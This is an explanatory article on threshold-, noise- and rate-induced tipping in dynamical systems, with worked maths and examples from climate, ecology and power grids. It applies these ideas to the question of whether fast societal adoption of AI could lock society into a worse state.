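# Rate-induced and noise-induced tipping, and whether the speed of AI diffusion is itself a risk

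## Stable states, thresholds and three ways a system can tip

A tipping point is where a small further change in conditions produces a large and often lasting shift in a system. For example, fertiliser can run off farmland into a clear lake for years with little effect before the lake fills with algae. The usual explanation is that the clear state cannot persist once the nutrient load passes a critical level. Work on climate and ecosystems has added two explanations that don't require a critical level. In noise-induced tipping, random shocks push a system out of its old state while outside conditions stay the same. In rate-induced tipping, outside conditions change too fast for the system to follow, even though a stable state exists at every stage of the change.

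A level of AI use that society would absorb over decades might do lasting damage if society reached it in a few years. Researchers have raised this possibility in print since 2023, and the concept of rate-induced tipping makes it precise. The terms needed to assess it come from the mathematics of dynamical systems, and a ball in a landscape with two valleys can illustrate nearly all of them.

### The ball and the two valleys

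A system with two stable states can be pictured as a ball on a curved surface with a valley on the left, a valley on the right and a ridge between them. The ball has no momentum, so its speed depends only on the slope under it. Its position $x$ represents the system's current state. For a society taking up AI, the state would be several quantities that affect one another, such as adoption and average skill. The shape of the surface depends on a driver, which is an outside condition that changes and affects the system. One possible driver is the benefit of using AI.

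Let the driver $h$ tilt the surface towards the right. A simple equation for the ball is then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3 + h,$$

and the height of the surface at $x$ is $x^4/4 - x^2/2 - hx$.

Holding $h$ fixed gives the frozen system, which is how the system would behave if the driver stopped at its present value. At $h = 0$ the ball has two stable states, $-1$ and $+1$, where it can rest and to which it returns after a small push. It can also balance at $0$, on top of the ridge, but any push sends it down one side. Every starting point to the left of $0$ leads to the left valley, and together these points form the left valley's basin of attraction. The ridge top is the basin boundary. A system with two stable states under the same conditions is bistable, and only its history determines which one it occupies.

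If the ball starts in the left valley and $h$ rises slowly, the valley gets shallower and its floor moves towards the ridge. At $h = 0.3$ the floor is at about $-0.79$ and the ridge at about $-0.34$, so the distance between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.45. At $h = 2/(3\sqrt{3})$, roughly 0.385, they meet and both disappear. That driver level is a fold. The ball then rolls into the right valley, whose floor is now near $1.15$. If $h$ returns to zero, the ball stays there, because the right valley still exists at $h = 0$. The ball goes back only when the driver falls below $-0.385$, where the right valley vanishes. Lock-in means staying in the new state after the conditions that caused the shift have gone.

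### Three ways to end up in the other valley

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) splits tipping into three types, which the literature calls B-tipping (caused by a bifurcation, the general term for a change such as a fold), N-tipping (caused by noise) and R-tipping (rate-dependent). Climate scientists already recognised shifts caused by folds and by noise. The paper's main contribution was the rate-dependent type, which had appeared in earlier work with little theory.

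In threshold-crossing tipping, or B-tipping, the valley disappears and the ball has to go somewhere else, as happened when the tilt rose. If the driver passes the fold and stays past it, the system tips however slowly the driver moved.

Noise-induced tipping can happen without any change in the surface. Shocks jostle the ball, and eventually a run of them carries it over the ridge. The average wait before an escape shrinks exponentially as the climb gets smaller. The ridge stands 0.25 above the left valley floor at $h = 0$, but only about 0.025 above it at $h = 0.3$. Because the old valley still exists, later shocks may carry the ball back. A single large shock can also tip the system. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* that shocks too weak to tip a system individually can tip it together if they arrive faster than it recovers.

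Rate-induced tipping needs a driver that moves the valleys. With the tilt back at zero, suppose a driver slides the whole surface 1.5 units to the left without changing its shape. The left valley floor moves from $-1$ to $-2.5$, the ridge from $0$ to $-1.5$, and the right valley floor from $1$ to $-0.5$. If the slide is slow, the ball keeps up and finishes at $-2.5$, still in the left valley. If the slide is instantaneous, the ball is still at $-1$, which is now to the right of the ridge, so it rolls into the right valley and settles at $-0.5$. The final landscape is the same in both cases, and no valley disappears in either. The critical rate, above which the ball tips, lies somewhere between these two speeds.

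A slide of only 0.8 would leave the ridge at $-0.8$, with the ball still on its left, so no speed could tip it. The larger slide can tip the ball because it produces what *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) calls basin instability, in which the system's starting position lies outside the basin that its stable state will have at the new driver level. This test is enough to determine whether rate-induced tipping is possible only when the system has one state variable. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2021) explains that a system with two or more can approach its stable state by a roundabout path and cross a boundary on the way.

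Ashwin and colleagues produced all three types of tipping in one climate model, a single equation for the average temperature of an ocean planet whose ice makes it reflect more sunlight when it is cold. Reducing the incoming sunlight by 0.0004 of its present strength each year made the warm state merge with the basin boundary and vanish. Random fluctuations tipped the planet while every parameter stayed constant. To get rate-induced tipping, they changed how reflectivity depends on temperature, moving between two fixed settings along a path on which the warm state never disappeared. At a rate parameter of 0.18 per year, the temperature moved away from the warm state and then returned, but at 0.19 it did not return.

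The list of types has since grown to seven in a count by Hastings and colleagues, including tipping that depends on where a cycling system is in its cycle. *Frequency-induced Tipping* (2026) adds another, in which a regular outside rhythm resonates with the system's own. Hastings and colleagues doubt that noise-induced and rate-induced tipping can be strictly separated when the noise is strongly correlated over time, since a slow random drift is also a changing condition. They also report that noise can lower the critical rate, so a system may tip under a fast change that it would have survived with less noise.

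### What the outcome alone reveals

The three kinds of tipping look much the same to an observer who sees only the system's state. A long steady period ends in a quick shift to a new condition that persists. To tell the mechanisms apart, the observer also needs a record of the driver and some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

| | What the driver did | Would a slower change have prevented the shift? | Is the old stable state still there afterwards? |
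| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold-crossing | passed a fold | no | no, unless the driver goes back |
| Noise-induced | possibly nothing | no; waiting gives shocks more time | yes |
| Rate-induced | changed quickly, passed no fold | yes | yes |

The last column matters for repair. After threshold-crossing tipping, no push will permanently return the system to its old state until the driver retreats. After the other two kinds of tipping, the old state is still viable under present conditions, so a large enough push would restore it.

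Tipping is easy to misread. An observer who knows only the level at which a rate-induced shift happened will probably infer a critical level that does not exist. The opposite error is more dangerous. If one country reaches some level of a driver over thirty years without harm, another may take this as proof that the level is safe at any speed. When noise causes the shift, people blame the last shock, although the same shock might have done nothing when the ridge was higher. Hastings and colleagues also describe systems that stay near a vanished state for a long time, so that the shift comes well after the change that caused it.

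### Why safe levels are not enough

Many risk assessments list the levels of a driver, such as warming or nutrient load, that mark the folds. Keeping the driver below every one of these levels guarantees only that the valley will not vanish.

Staying below a critical level helps somewhat against noise, since the ridge is usually higher far from a fold. But a tilt of 0.3 is within the safe limit of 0.385, and the ball there has to climb only a tenth as high as it does at zero tilt. Staying below a critical level may not help at all against rate-induced tipping. The sliding landscape has no fold at any position, so it has no critical levels, yet the ball can still end up in the wrong valley. A limit on the total size of the shift would protect the ball (anything under 1 unit is safe), but that limit depends on the system's current state and can fail when there are more state variables.

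After a football semi-final in 1990, electricity demand in England rose so fast that the grid came close to a blackout. The operators had prepared for high demand, but they had not foreseen that the match would go to extra time and penalties, and when it ended, demand climbed faster than controllers could react. Ritchie and colleagues say that this was "arguably" a rate-induced effect. The hedge seems right, because they support the claim with a simplified grid model, not a reconstruction of the night itself. In the model, fast rises in demand cause a blackout at levels that slow rises reach safely. The researchers conclude more generally that controlling how fast a driver changes matters as much as controlling where it stops.

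Wieczorek and colleagues note that rate-induced tipping may occur even when the driver changes much more slowly than the system recovers from a disturbance. Tipping depends on how fast the valley moves. If each unit of change in the driver moves the valley ten units, the valley reaches its critical speed when the driver is changing at only a tenth of that speed.

### The dispute over the definition

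Researchers would all agree that the ball on the wrong side of the ridge has tipped, but they disagree about how to define rate-induced tipping in general, and in particular how to distinguish a system that has tipped from one that is only lagging.

Ashwin and colleagues began with a distance. They drew a "tipping radius" around the moving stable state and counted the system as tipped once it got that far away. Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau (2021), in *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping*, have a counterexample. Take a system that chases an exponentially growing target:

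$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -(x - e^{rt}).$$

The state converges to the curve $e^{rt}/(1+r)$ from any starting point. With $r = 1/2$, this curve is always two-thirds of the target, so the absolute gap between state and target eventually exceeds any radius. But no abrupt change occurs at any value of $r$, and the system has no other state to fall into.

*Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek, 2015) instead defines tipping by where the system ends up. If the driver starts at one constant level and settles at another, the system tracks its moving stable state when it ends where that state ends, however far it strayed in between. Otherwise it has tipped. This definition doesn't cover drivers that never settle, or systems that make a large excursion and then return, since those systems end in the same place above and below the critical rate. Wieczorek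 and colleagues included some of these excursions by looking at the trajectory at exactly the critical rate, which ends on the boundary rather than in a stable state.

Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau propose removing the moving stable state from the definition, so that a system tips when the path that used to attract neighbouring trajectories stops attracting them. This agrees with the 2015 definition under standard assumptions for systems with one variable and a driver that settles, but they say nobody yet knows whether it does for several variables. Rate-induced tipping is also not entirely separate from folds. *Critical transitions for scalar nonautonomous systems with concave nonlinearities* (2023) proves that, for one class of single-variable equations, every such tipping point is a collision between an attracting and a repelling solution, which amounts to a fold among moving paths.

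The choice of definition changes what would count as evidence about AI. If schools and courts fall further behind the technology every year, they will eventually meet the radius definition. They will meet the destination definition only if they end up in a different place from where a slower change would have led. The destination definition is therefore the relevant one for lasting damage. However, the benefit of using AI has no obvious ceiling, and the 2015 definition does not cover a driver that never settles. In practice, this means choosing a time horizon and asking which basin society is in at that point.

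### What a judge of the AI case must establish

Ritchie and colleagues think rate-induced tipping is probably common wherever people force rapid change on a system, and they name the economy as a candidate. That is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence about any particular society because their models are deliberately simple and they claim only qualitative patterns. For AI, four conditions have to hold, and there is little point in working on a later one while an earlier one is missing.

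1. Two stable states under the same conditions. It must be possible for a workforce that has kept its skills and one that has lost them, say, to sustain themselves at the same level of AI benefit. If there is only one stable state, fast change can still cause a long and painful excursion, but the system comes back.
2. A driver, distinct from the state. Adoption responds to skill and skill to adoption, so adoption belongs to the state, while the benefit of using AI can act from outside. For rate-induced tipping the driver must also move the stable state far enough to put society's present position on the wrong side of the future boundary.
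3. A speed limit or a barrier. For rate this is the critical rate, which in the simplest models is the recovery speed multiplied by the distance the system can lag before it crosses the ridge. For noise it is the height of the ridge compared with the size of the shocks, from which the escape time follows.
4. Measured speeds. Someone has to estimate how fast the driver is moving society's stable state and how fast society closes the gap, in the same units. Figures for how quickly people take up AI tools supply neither number by themselves.

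## How to find the critical rate of change

If a landscape keeps its shape as it moves, a change of coordinates is enough to find the critical rate exactly. Ashwin and colleagues show how, using a system with one valley, one ridge and a driver $\lambda$ that rises at a constant rate $r$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (x+\lambda)^2 - \mu, \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = r.$$

The positive constant $\mu$ sets the depth of the valley. If $\lambda$ stops moving, the system can rest on the valley floor at $x = -\lambda - \sqrt{\mu}$ or balance on the ridge at $x = -\lambda + \sqrt{\mu}$. There is no second valley, so a system that crosses the ridge runs off towards infinity, which counts as tipping. As $\lambda$ rises, the floor and the ridge both move left at speed $r$. They stay $2\sqrt{\mu}$ apart, so there is no fold at any level of $\lambda$.

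### Moving with the landscape

Let $y = x + \lambda$, which is the system's position relative to the point midway between floor and ridge. Then $dy/dt$ is $dx/dt$ plus $r$, so

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y^2 - \mu + r.$$

This equation contains the driver's speed $r$ but not its position. When $r$ is smaller than $\mu$, the equation has a stable resting point at $y = -\sqrt{\mu - r}$, so the system follows the moving valley floor at a fixed distance behind it. The resting point disappears at $r = \mu$, and above that rate $dy/dt$ is positive everywhere, so the system escapes from any starting position. The critical rate is therefore $\mu$.

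With $\mu = 1$, the floor is at $-1$ and the ridge is at $+1$. At $r = 0.9$, the system settles at $y = -\sqrt{0.1}$ (about $-0.32$) and trails the floor by 0.68 for as long as the driver keeps rising. At $r = 1.1$, it slows to a speed of 0.1 at $y = 0$ but never stops.

The critical rate is $\mu$ because the slope pulls the system back towards the floor at speed $\mu - y^2$, which reaches its maximum of $\mu$ halfway up, at $y = 0$. If the driver moves faster than that, the system cannot keep up. In any one-variable landscape that slides endlessly without changing shape, the critical rate is the steepest slope between floor and ridge. For the ball in two valleys, that slope is $2/(3\sqrt{3})$, about 0.385. This is also the tilt that destroyed the left valley in the stationary landscape, because a steady slide enters the equation in the moving coordinates exactly as a tilt does.

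A common shortcut for estimating the critical rate is to multiply the recovery rate near the valley floor by the distance to the ridge. Here both are $2\sqrt{\mu}$, so the estimate is $4\mu$, four times the true value. The shortcut fails because the pull weakens as the system approaches the ridge. In models where a fixed adaptation rate sets the limit, the pull keeps growing with the gap, so their critical rates may be too high.

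The critical rate also depends on where the system starts. Ashwin and colleagues find that a system starting at $y_0$, between 0 and the ridge, has a critical rate of $\mu - y_0^2$. With $\mu = 1$, a system that a shock has moved to 0.5 tips at any rate above 0.75, and one moved to 0.9 tips at any rate above 0.19.

### Speed and total change

So far the driver has risen forever. If it stops, the ordinary landscape returns, and the system recovers unless it has already passed the ridge. With $\mu = 1$, it has to travel from $y = -1$ to $y = 1$ while the driver is still moving. At a rate $r$ above 1, this takes

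$$T = \int_{-1}^{1}\frac{dy}{y^2 + r - 1} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{r-1}}\arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt{r-1}},$$

and in that time the driver moves by $rT$. That is the smallest total change that can tip the system at that speed.

| Rate $r$ | Time to reach the ridge | Total change needed to tip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or less | never | no amount is enough |
| 1.01 | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| 1.1 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
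| 2 | 1.57 | 3.14 (exactly $\pi$) |
| 5 | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| instant | 0 | anything over 2 |

The table can also be read in reverse, to find the critical rate for a given total rise in the driver. The critical rate is about 1.5 for a total rise of about 4, and 2 for a rise of $\pi$. If the driver will rise by less than 2, there is no critical rate. The ball in two valleys follows the same pattern. For the slide of 1.5 units, the same calculation gives a critical speed of about 0.82, more than double the 0.385 for an endless slide.

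Ritchie and colleagues find a similar trade-off in a model that also has a fold. When the driver moves to a new level and stays there, the critical rate falls as the size of the change grows. At very low speeds, only a change that reaches the fold tips the system. At very high speeds, a smaller change is enough if it shifts the basin of attraction so far that the old state falls outside it.

Researchers can define a critical rate more carefully by fixing the size of the change and the shape of its path over time, then stretching or squeezing that path in time. The critical rate is the amount of squeezing at which the system tips. A critical rate for a steady rise therefore doesn't carry over to a rise that starts slowly and then surges, even if the two have the same average speed.

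For some systems the effect of the path has an exact formula. Yoshioka (2026), in *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect*, studies a population that dies out if it stays below a minimum size, which ecologists call an Allee threshold. The driver is the threshold itself, $a$, which changes over time. If $K$ is the largest population the habitat can support, $X_0$ the starting population (below $K$) and $g$ the growth rate, the population dies out exactly when

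$$g\int_0^\infty \exp\left(-g\int_0^s \ln\frac{K}{a_u}\,du\right)ds \;>\; \frac{1}{\ln(K/X_0)}.$$

The left side adds up the pressure over the whole history of $a$. If $a$ is constant, the condition reduces to the expected $X_0 < a$. When $a$ varies, the population can survive a period below the threshold if the threshold falls again soon enough. Neither the peak value of $a$ nor its peak speed alone decides the outcome.

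### The basin test

The last row of the table is an example of basin instability, in which the old stable state lies outside the basin of the new one. Checking for it requires only the landscapes at different driver levels. When it is present, a very slow change and a very fast one lead to different outcomes. The system's path varies continuously with the speed of the change, so at some speed in between, the system must end exactly on the boundary between the two outcomes. That speed is a critical rate.

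In the worked case, the old state is at $x = -1$, and a rise of $\Delta$ in the driver moves the ridge to $1 - \Delta$. The old state lies outside the new basin when $\Delta > 2$, which agrees with the table.

The test can also rule out tipping in a system with one variable. A lagging system always lies within the range its stable state has already covered, so it cannot cross the ridge if the ridge never enters that range. Checking this requires comparing the stable state at each driver level with the ridge at every later level, because a dangerous level may lie in the middle of the path.

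With more variables, the test can no longer rule tipping out, but it can still show that tipping is possible. Wieczorek and colleagues prove this for any number of dimensions, as long as the driver eventually settles and the boundary is of a regular kind. Ritchie and colleagues found that the test worked in both directions in all their examples, but they present this as an observation about those models, not a theorem.

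The test shows whether a critical rate exists but not what it is. In most models, the researcher has to simulate the change at two speeds, one that the system can follow and one that tips it, then try the speed halfway between and repeat until the gap between the two speeds is small enough. Close to the critical rate, the system's path lingers near the boundary before it goes one way or the other. Wieczorek and colleagues build on this with a more precise method that searches directly for the path that ends on the boundary.

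### Why a slow change can be too fast

A driver can tip a system even if the driver changes far more slowly than the system recovers from a disturbance.

Hennessy, Popović and Sattar (2026), in *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction*, provide a clean example with predators and prey in a deteriorating habitat. In rescaled units, prey density $u$ and predator density $v$ follow

$$\varepsilon\frac{du}{d\tau} = u(1-\phi u)(u-a) - uv, \qquad \frac{dv}{d\tau} = v(u-1).$$

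The driver $\phi$ rises as the habitat's capacity for prey falls. The constant $a = 0.5$ is the Allee threshold, and with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, prey numbers respond far faster than predator numbers. One unit of time is roughly a predator's lifespan. Coexistence and extinction are both stable when $\phi$ is between 0.667 and 1. The driver rises from 0.717 to 0.95, so it stays within that range.

The two species survive at $r = 0.01$, and both die out at $r = 0.03$. Hennessy and colleagues' formula gives a critical rate of about 0.019. But near the starting point, a small disturbance shrinks at a rate of about 1.9 per unit of time, a hundred times the critical rate. At the critical rate, the driver takes about 12 predator lifespans to cover its range, more than twenty times as long as the system needs to recover from a small disturbance.

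This happens because predators decline only when prey are scarce. As the habitat gets poorer, the stable number of predators falls in proportion to $1-\phi$. For the actual number to fall as fast, prey density must stay about $r/(1-\phi)$ below its usual value of 1. Early in the change, this shortfall is 0.035 at $r = 0.01$ and 0.106 at $r = 0.03$, and prey collapse if it exceeds 0.052. This gives a rough critical rate of 0.015, somewhat below the true value because prey can tolerate a larger shortfall as $\phi$ rises.

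The basin test leads to the same conclusion. At $\phi = 0.95$ the prey can sustain a predator density of at most 0.073, but the old state has 0.142. An instant rise in $\phi$ of only about 0.005 would cause extinction, although the system can follow a gradual rise of 0.23. In the formula, the critical rate is also proportional to the distance between the starting level and 0.667, where coexistence loses its stability. So a system that begins close to a threshold has a low critical rate even if the driver is moving away from that threshold.

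Peat soils are the best-known example from climate science. Microbes release heat as they decompose peat, and they work faster when it is warmer. *Soil microbes define dangerous rates of climate change*, a University of Exeter press release from 2010, describes the "compost bomb" as a runaway that begins when microbes make heat faster than it can escape. O'Sullivan, Mulchrone and Wieczorek (2022), in *Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires*, set out the underlying model, which Catherine Luke and Peter Cox introduced. With new letters for two constants that would clash with those above, it is

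$$q\frac{dT}{dt} = -k(T - T_a) + A\,C\,R(T), \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = \Pi - C\,R(T).$$

Here $T$ is soil temperature, $T_a$ is air temperature (the driver) and $C$ is the carbon in the soil. Plants add carbon at rate $\Pi$, and microbes decompose a fraction $R(T)$ of the soil carbon each year, where $R(T)$ grows as $e^{\alpha T}$. The constants $q$, $k$ and $A$ are the soil's heat capacity, its heat loss per degree and the heat from each unit of carbon decomposed. At any fixed air temperature, the system settles from every starting point into the same stable state, in which the soil is warmer than the air by $D = A\Pi/k$.

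The danger arises because soil carbon responds slowly. Warmer soil eventually holds less carbon, but if the air warms quickly, the soil still holds the stock it built up in a colder climate, which is too much fuel. The equations give a critical warming rate if soil temperature adjusts much faster than carbon does. When heat production and heat loss balance, one extra degree in the soil raises loss by $k$ and production by $\alpha k(T-T_a)$. The balance therefore becomes unstable once the soil is more than $1/\alpha$ warmer than the air.

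Near that limit, air that warms at rate $r$ raises heat production by a fraction $\alpha r$ each year, while the loss of carbon lowers it by a fraction $R(1-\alpha D)$. The soil cannot pass the limit as long as

$$r < \frac{R\,(1-\alpha D)}{\alpha},$$

with $R$ taken at the soil temperature where the balance would break down at the start of the warming. Suppose, purely for illustration, that decomposition speeds up 2.5 times for every 10 °C, that $R$ is 3 per cent a year and that $\alpha D$ is 0.75. The safe rate is then about 0.08 °C a year, or 8 °C a century. With $\alpha D$ at 0.9 it falls to about 3 °C a century. These are not estimates for any real peatland, but they show why insulation matters so much: a smaller $k$ makes $D$ larger. Luke expected the instability to be most likely in drying organic soils under an insulating layer of lichen or moss.

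Wieczorek, Ashwin and colleagues (2011), in *Excitability in ramped systems*, had already explained the runaway mathematically and given a general condition for a critical rate. They called the condition necessary and sufficient, but a later correction reduced it to sufficient only. The original model let the soil reach unrealistically high temperatures because it left out the death of microbes in very hot soil. O'Sullivan and colleagues added this, then drove the model with seasonal temperatures based on records from Cherskii in Siberia and one summer heatwave in the tenth year. The soil jumped to a hot state that lasted more than a decade and released most of its carbon, then took over a century to recover. The model has no second stable state, so this slow recovery is not lock-in in the strict sense.

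### When there is no single critical rate

The calculations so far assume that the system starts at rest, that the driver moves to a new level and stays there, and that a simple boundary separates the outcomes. Without those assumptions, "the critical rate" may be several numbers, a range or a probability.

If the driver rises and then returns, the outcome can switch between tipping and not tipping more than once as the speed increases. Ritchie and colleagues found up to three critical rates for a driver that goes slightly past a fold and comes back. If the driver moves very slowly, it spends too long past the fold and the system tips. At a somewhat higher speed the system is safe, but at a higher speed still it tips because it cannot follow the driver back. At the highest speeds the driver returns before the system has responded much, so the system does not tip. The order depends on the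 system, and in some networks slowing the driver hardly helps.

If the system is oscillating, the timing of the change matters. Suppose a periodic force swings the ball between $-1.2$ and $-0.8$, and the landscape suddenly slides 1 unit to the left, which puts the ridge at $-1$. The ball tips if it is in the right half of its swing at that moment. Hastings and colleagues call this partial tipping, and point out that the effect of speed is then less clear-cut, and that over some ranges a faster change can even make tipping less likely. For a chaotic system, they recommend using a distribution of tipping probabilities instead of a single critical value.

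Some basins interlock so finely that magnifying their boundary always reveals more of both. *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (Wang, Zheng and Altmann, 2026) shows that such a fractal boundary produces infinitely many critical rates, which themselves form a fractal. In its simplest example, the system always keeps up at rates below 0.771 and always tips at rates above 1.073. Between those rates, the outcome alternates infinitely many times. At one rate near 0.962, changing it by one part in a billion reverses the outcome.

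A pendulum with friction and a regular push, which a physics class could build, can also have more than one critical rate. Researchers raised the strength of the push from zero to a fixed level at different rates and checked whether the pendulum kept its original rhythm. The lowest critical rate was about 0.04 and the highest about 13, so the uncertain range covered a factor of more than 300.

In a third system, the Hénon map (a standard two-variable example of chaos), the set of critical rates had a fractal dimension of about 0.66. The share of rates with an uncertain outcome is therefore roughly proportional to the measurement error raised to the power 0.34, so halving that share requires measuring the rate about seven and a half times as precisely.

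Wang and colleagues give three conditions for this behaviour. The boundary must be fractal at the driver's final level, the old state must lie outside the new basin, and the system must respond continuously to changes in the driver. When they moved the Hénon map to a final setting with a smooth boundary, the fractal disappeared. In their simplest example, a driver that rose steadily without stopping also gave a single critical rate, but the fractal returned when the driver rose fast at first and then slowed.

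A speed limit is still possible in these fractal cases, because the system always keeps up below the lowest critical rate. Between the lowest and highest critical rates, nobody can tell in practice which speeds are safe, and one safe trial in that range is almost no evidence that the next will be safe.

O'Sullivan and colleagues describe a milder version in peat. The soil always eventually returns to the same state, so no sharp boundary separates large excursions from small ones, and their model has a critical range of warming rates instead of a single critical rate.

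### What is proved, simulated and observed

The firmest results are mathematical. Wieczorek and colleagues prove that a system follows its stable state if the driver changes slowly enough, and that the basin test is sufficient when the conditions described above hold. Hennessy and colleagues prove that a critical rate exists in the limit where prey respond instantly, and confirm by simulation that their formula works when prey respond quickly but not instantly. Wang and colleagues support their account of fractals with simulations and a heuristic argument, not a full proof. These results establish that rate-induced tipping can happen, and when, in systems that obey the equations, but they don't establish that any particular forest or economy does.

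Most of the remaining work uses simulations, usually with a handful of variables. Larger models have produced similar behaviour in a few cases. Ritchie and colleagues cite coupled ocean-atmosphere climate models in which the Atlantic's overturning circulation collapses if carbon dioxide or fresh water increases fast enough. O'Sullivan and colleagues credit a peat model of medium complexity with the first example of the peat runaway, although its developers did not emphasise the role of speed. However, in *The compost bomb instability in the continuum limit*, Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2021) call the instability "proposed" and say that Earth system models leave it out.

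Nerve cells are the most direct physical example that Wieczorek and colleagues mention. Most types of nerve fire when the voltage across them passes a certain level. Type III nerves can adjust to a slow rise up to very high voltages, and they fire only if the voltage rises fast enough. An experimenter can therefore test for a critical rate by raising the voltage to the same level at different speeds. But a nerve returns to rest after firing, so the firing is evidence for a critical rate and not for a lasting shift.

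The evidence from nature is much weaker. In *Rate-induced tipping in ecosystems and climate*, Feudel (2023) lists shifts that scientists have observed, such as algae overgrowing coral reefs and shallow lakes turning cloudy, but as examples of tipping caused by crossing a threshold, and she notes that ecologists dispute even the thresholds. "Zombie fires" do occur in peatlands, where they disappear from the surface, smoulder through the winter and return in spring. O'Sullivan and colleagues propose rate-induced tipping as a main cause, but the usual explanation is that surface wildfires start them. The near-blackout after the 1990 football match remains an arguable case of rate-induced tipping.

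The critical rate is hard to find partly because there is seldom a comparable natural system that went through the same change more slowly. Feudel adds that, depending on how fast conditions change, a single history can fail to show that a new stable state has appeared.

The closest thing to a social example is Yoshioka's extinction model, which he fitted to the membership of Japan's inland fishery cooperatives from 1963 to 2023. The model reproduces the rise and later fall in membership, and Yoshioka offers this as a proof of concept. But the model's driver can follow almost any path, which makes a single rise and fall easy to fit, and a steady loss of young recruits might produce the same curve without any tipping.

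## How to estimate the chance that shocks tip a system

Random shocks will eventually push a system out of any basin whose edge has a finite height, so it is useful to estimate how long this takes on average, which is called the escape time. For small, frequent shocks, a formula that the physicist Hendrik Kramers published in 1940 estimates it well.

The formula needs a precise version of noise. Let $V(x)$ be the height of the landscape and let random pushes act on the ball as it rolls:

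$$dx = -V'(x)\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

The term $dW$ stands for Gaussian noise, a continuous stream of tiny independent pushes whose sizes follow a bell curve. The number $\sigma$ is the noise strength. On flat ground, the pushes would move the ball a typical distance of $\sigma$ in one unit of time and $2\sigma$ in four units.

### Kramers' formula

If $a$ is the valley floor, $b$ the ridge and $\Delta V = V(b)-V(a)$ the height of the climb, the escape time is roughly

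$$T \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{V''(a)\,|V''(b)|}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,\Delta V}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The exponential affects the wait most. It depends on the barrier height divided by the square of the noise strength, so doubling the barrier changes the exponent as much as cutting the noise by about 30 per cent. The fraction in front depends on $V''$, the curvature of the landscape at the floor and at the ridge. Berglund (2011) notes in *Kramers' law*, a review of the proofs, that gentler curvature makes the wait longer. On a flat ridge top, for example, the ball lingers and often rolls back. With several state variables, a mountain pass that is broad from side to side shortens the wait.

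For the ball in two valleys at zero tilt, the landscape is $V = x^4/4 - x^2/2$ and its curvature is $3x^2 - 1$. The curvature is 2 at the left floor and $-1$ at the ridge, so the fraction is $2\pi/\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.44. The barrier height is 0.25, so the formula becomes $T \approx 4.44\,e^{0.5/\sigma^2}$.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Escape time | Chance of tipping within 100 time units | Within 1,000 |
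| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | about 100 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.3 | about 1,150 | 8% | 58% |
| 0.2 | about 1.2 million | 0.008% | 0.08% |

Halving the noise from 0.4 to 0.2 makes the wait about 12,000 times as long. This sensitivity is the main practical difficulty. If the true noise is 0.22 and an analyst estimates 0.2, the estimated wait will be almost nine times too long. Tilting the landscape has a similarly large effect. At a noise strength of 0.1, the wait is about $2\times10^{22}$ units with no tilt and about 1,300 units at a tilt of 0.3, which is still short of the fold.

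The formula is an approximation that improves as the noise gets weaker relative to the barrier. For one variable, you can check it against an exact double integral. At a noise strength of 0.4, the integral gives about 120 units and the formula gives 100, which is about a sixth too low. Papers also express noise strength differently. Berglund's $\varepsilon$ and the $D$ that other researchers use both equal $\sigma^2/2$, so someone who reads $D = 0.2$ as $\sigma = 0.2$ will calculate a wait of 1.2 million units instead of about 15.

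Returning may be far harder than escaping. At a tilt of 0.3, the ball has to climb about 0.025 to leave the left valley and about 0.617 to leave the right one. Noise that quickly pushes the ball out of the left valley would almost never push it back.

### From a wait to a probability

When the noise is weak, escape times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of tipping within a period $t$ is

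$$P = 1 - e^{-t/T}.$$

The last two columns of the table use this formula. Half of all systems will have tipped by $0.69\,T$, well before the average. Escapes are also memoryless, meaning that a system that has lasted a long time is no more or less likely to tip in the next year than it was at the start. Ashwin and colleagues describe a simple climate model by Sutera in which random jumps between a warm and a cold state take about 100,000 years on average. That matches the observed average, but Sutera's analysis did not explain why the real transitions come at fairly regular intervals, since memoryless escapes would be irregular.

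Applying the model to a real system requires converting its unit of time into years. Near the bottom of the left well, a small disturbance fades at a rate of 2 per unit, so the recovery time is half a unit. If an institution takes five years to recover from a small disturbance, one unit is ten years. A noise strength of 0.3 then gives an escape time of about 11,500 years, or a chance of escape of roughly 0.9 per cent per century.

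An observer can estimate the noise strength in a similar way from the system's everyday fluctuations. Near a valley floor, the standard deviation of the ball's position is $\sigma/\sqrt{2V''(a)}$, which here is $\sigma/2$. At a noise strength of 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.15 and the ridge is nearly seven standard deviations away, so the everyday fluctuations would not look alarming.

Working backwards from a tolerable risk is often more useful. To keep the chance of tipping within 100 units below 1 per cent, the noise has to stay below about 0.25, and to keep it below 0.01 per cent, below about 0.20. Cutting the noise by a fifth therefore reduces the risk a hundredfold, but only if the shocks are small and frequent.

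### Rare, large shocks

If shocks follow a bell curve, very large pushes are so unlikely that the ball can escape only through a long run of small pushes in the same direction. Many real shocks are instead heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a jump larger than $y$ falls only as a power, $y^{-\alpha}$. A smaller $\alpha$ makes extreme jumps more common.

Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2004), in *First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations*, proved what happens to the escape time when such jumps act together with Gaussian noise. They split the noise into small and large jumps and showed that, when the noise is weak, the small ones barely disturb the system. It sits near the valley floor until one jump is long enough to clear the boundary. If the boundary is a distance $d$ away on one side and $\varepsilon$ is the scale of the jumps, the escape time is approximately

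$$T \approx \alpha\left(\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The barrier height is absent from this formula. A jump passes over the ridge without climbing it, so only the horizontal distance counts.

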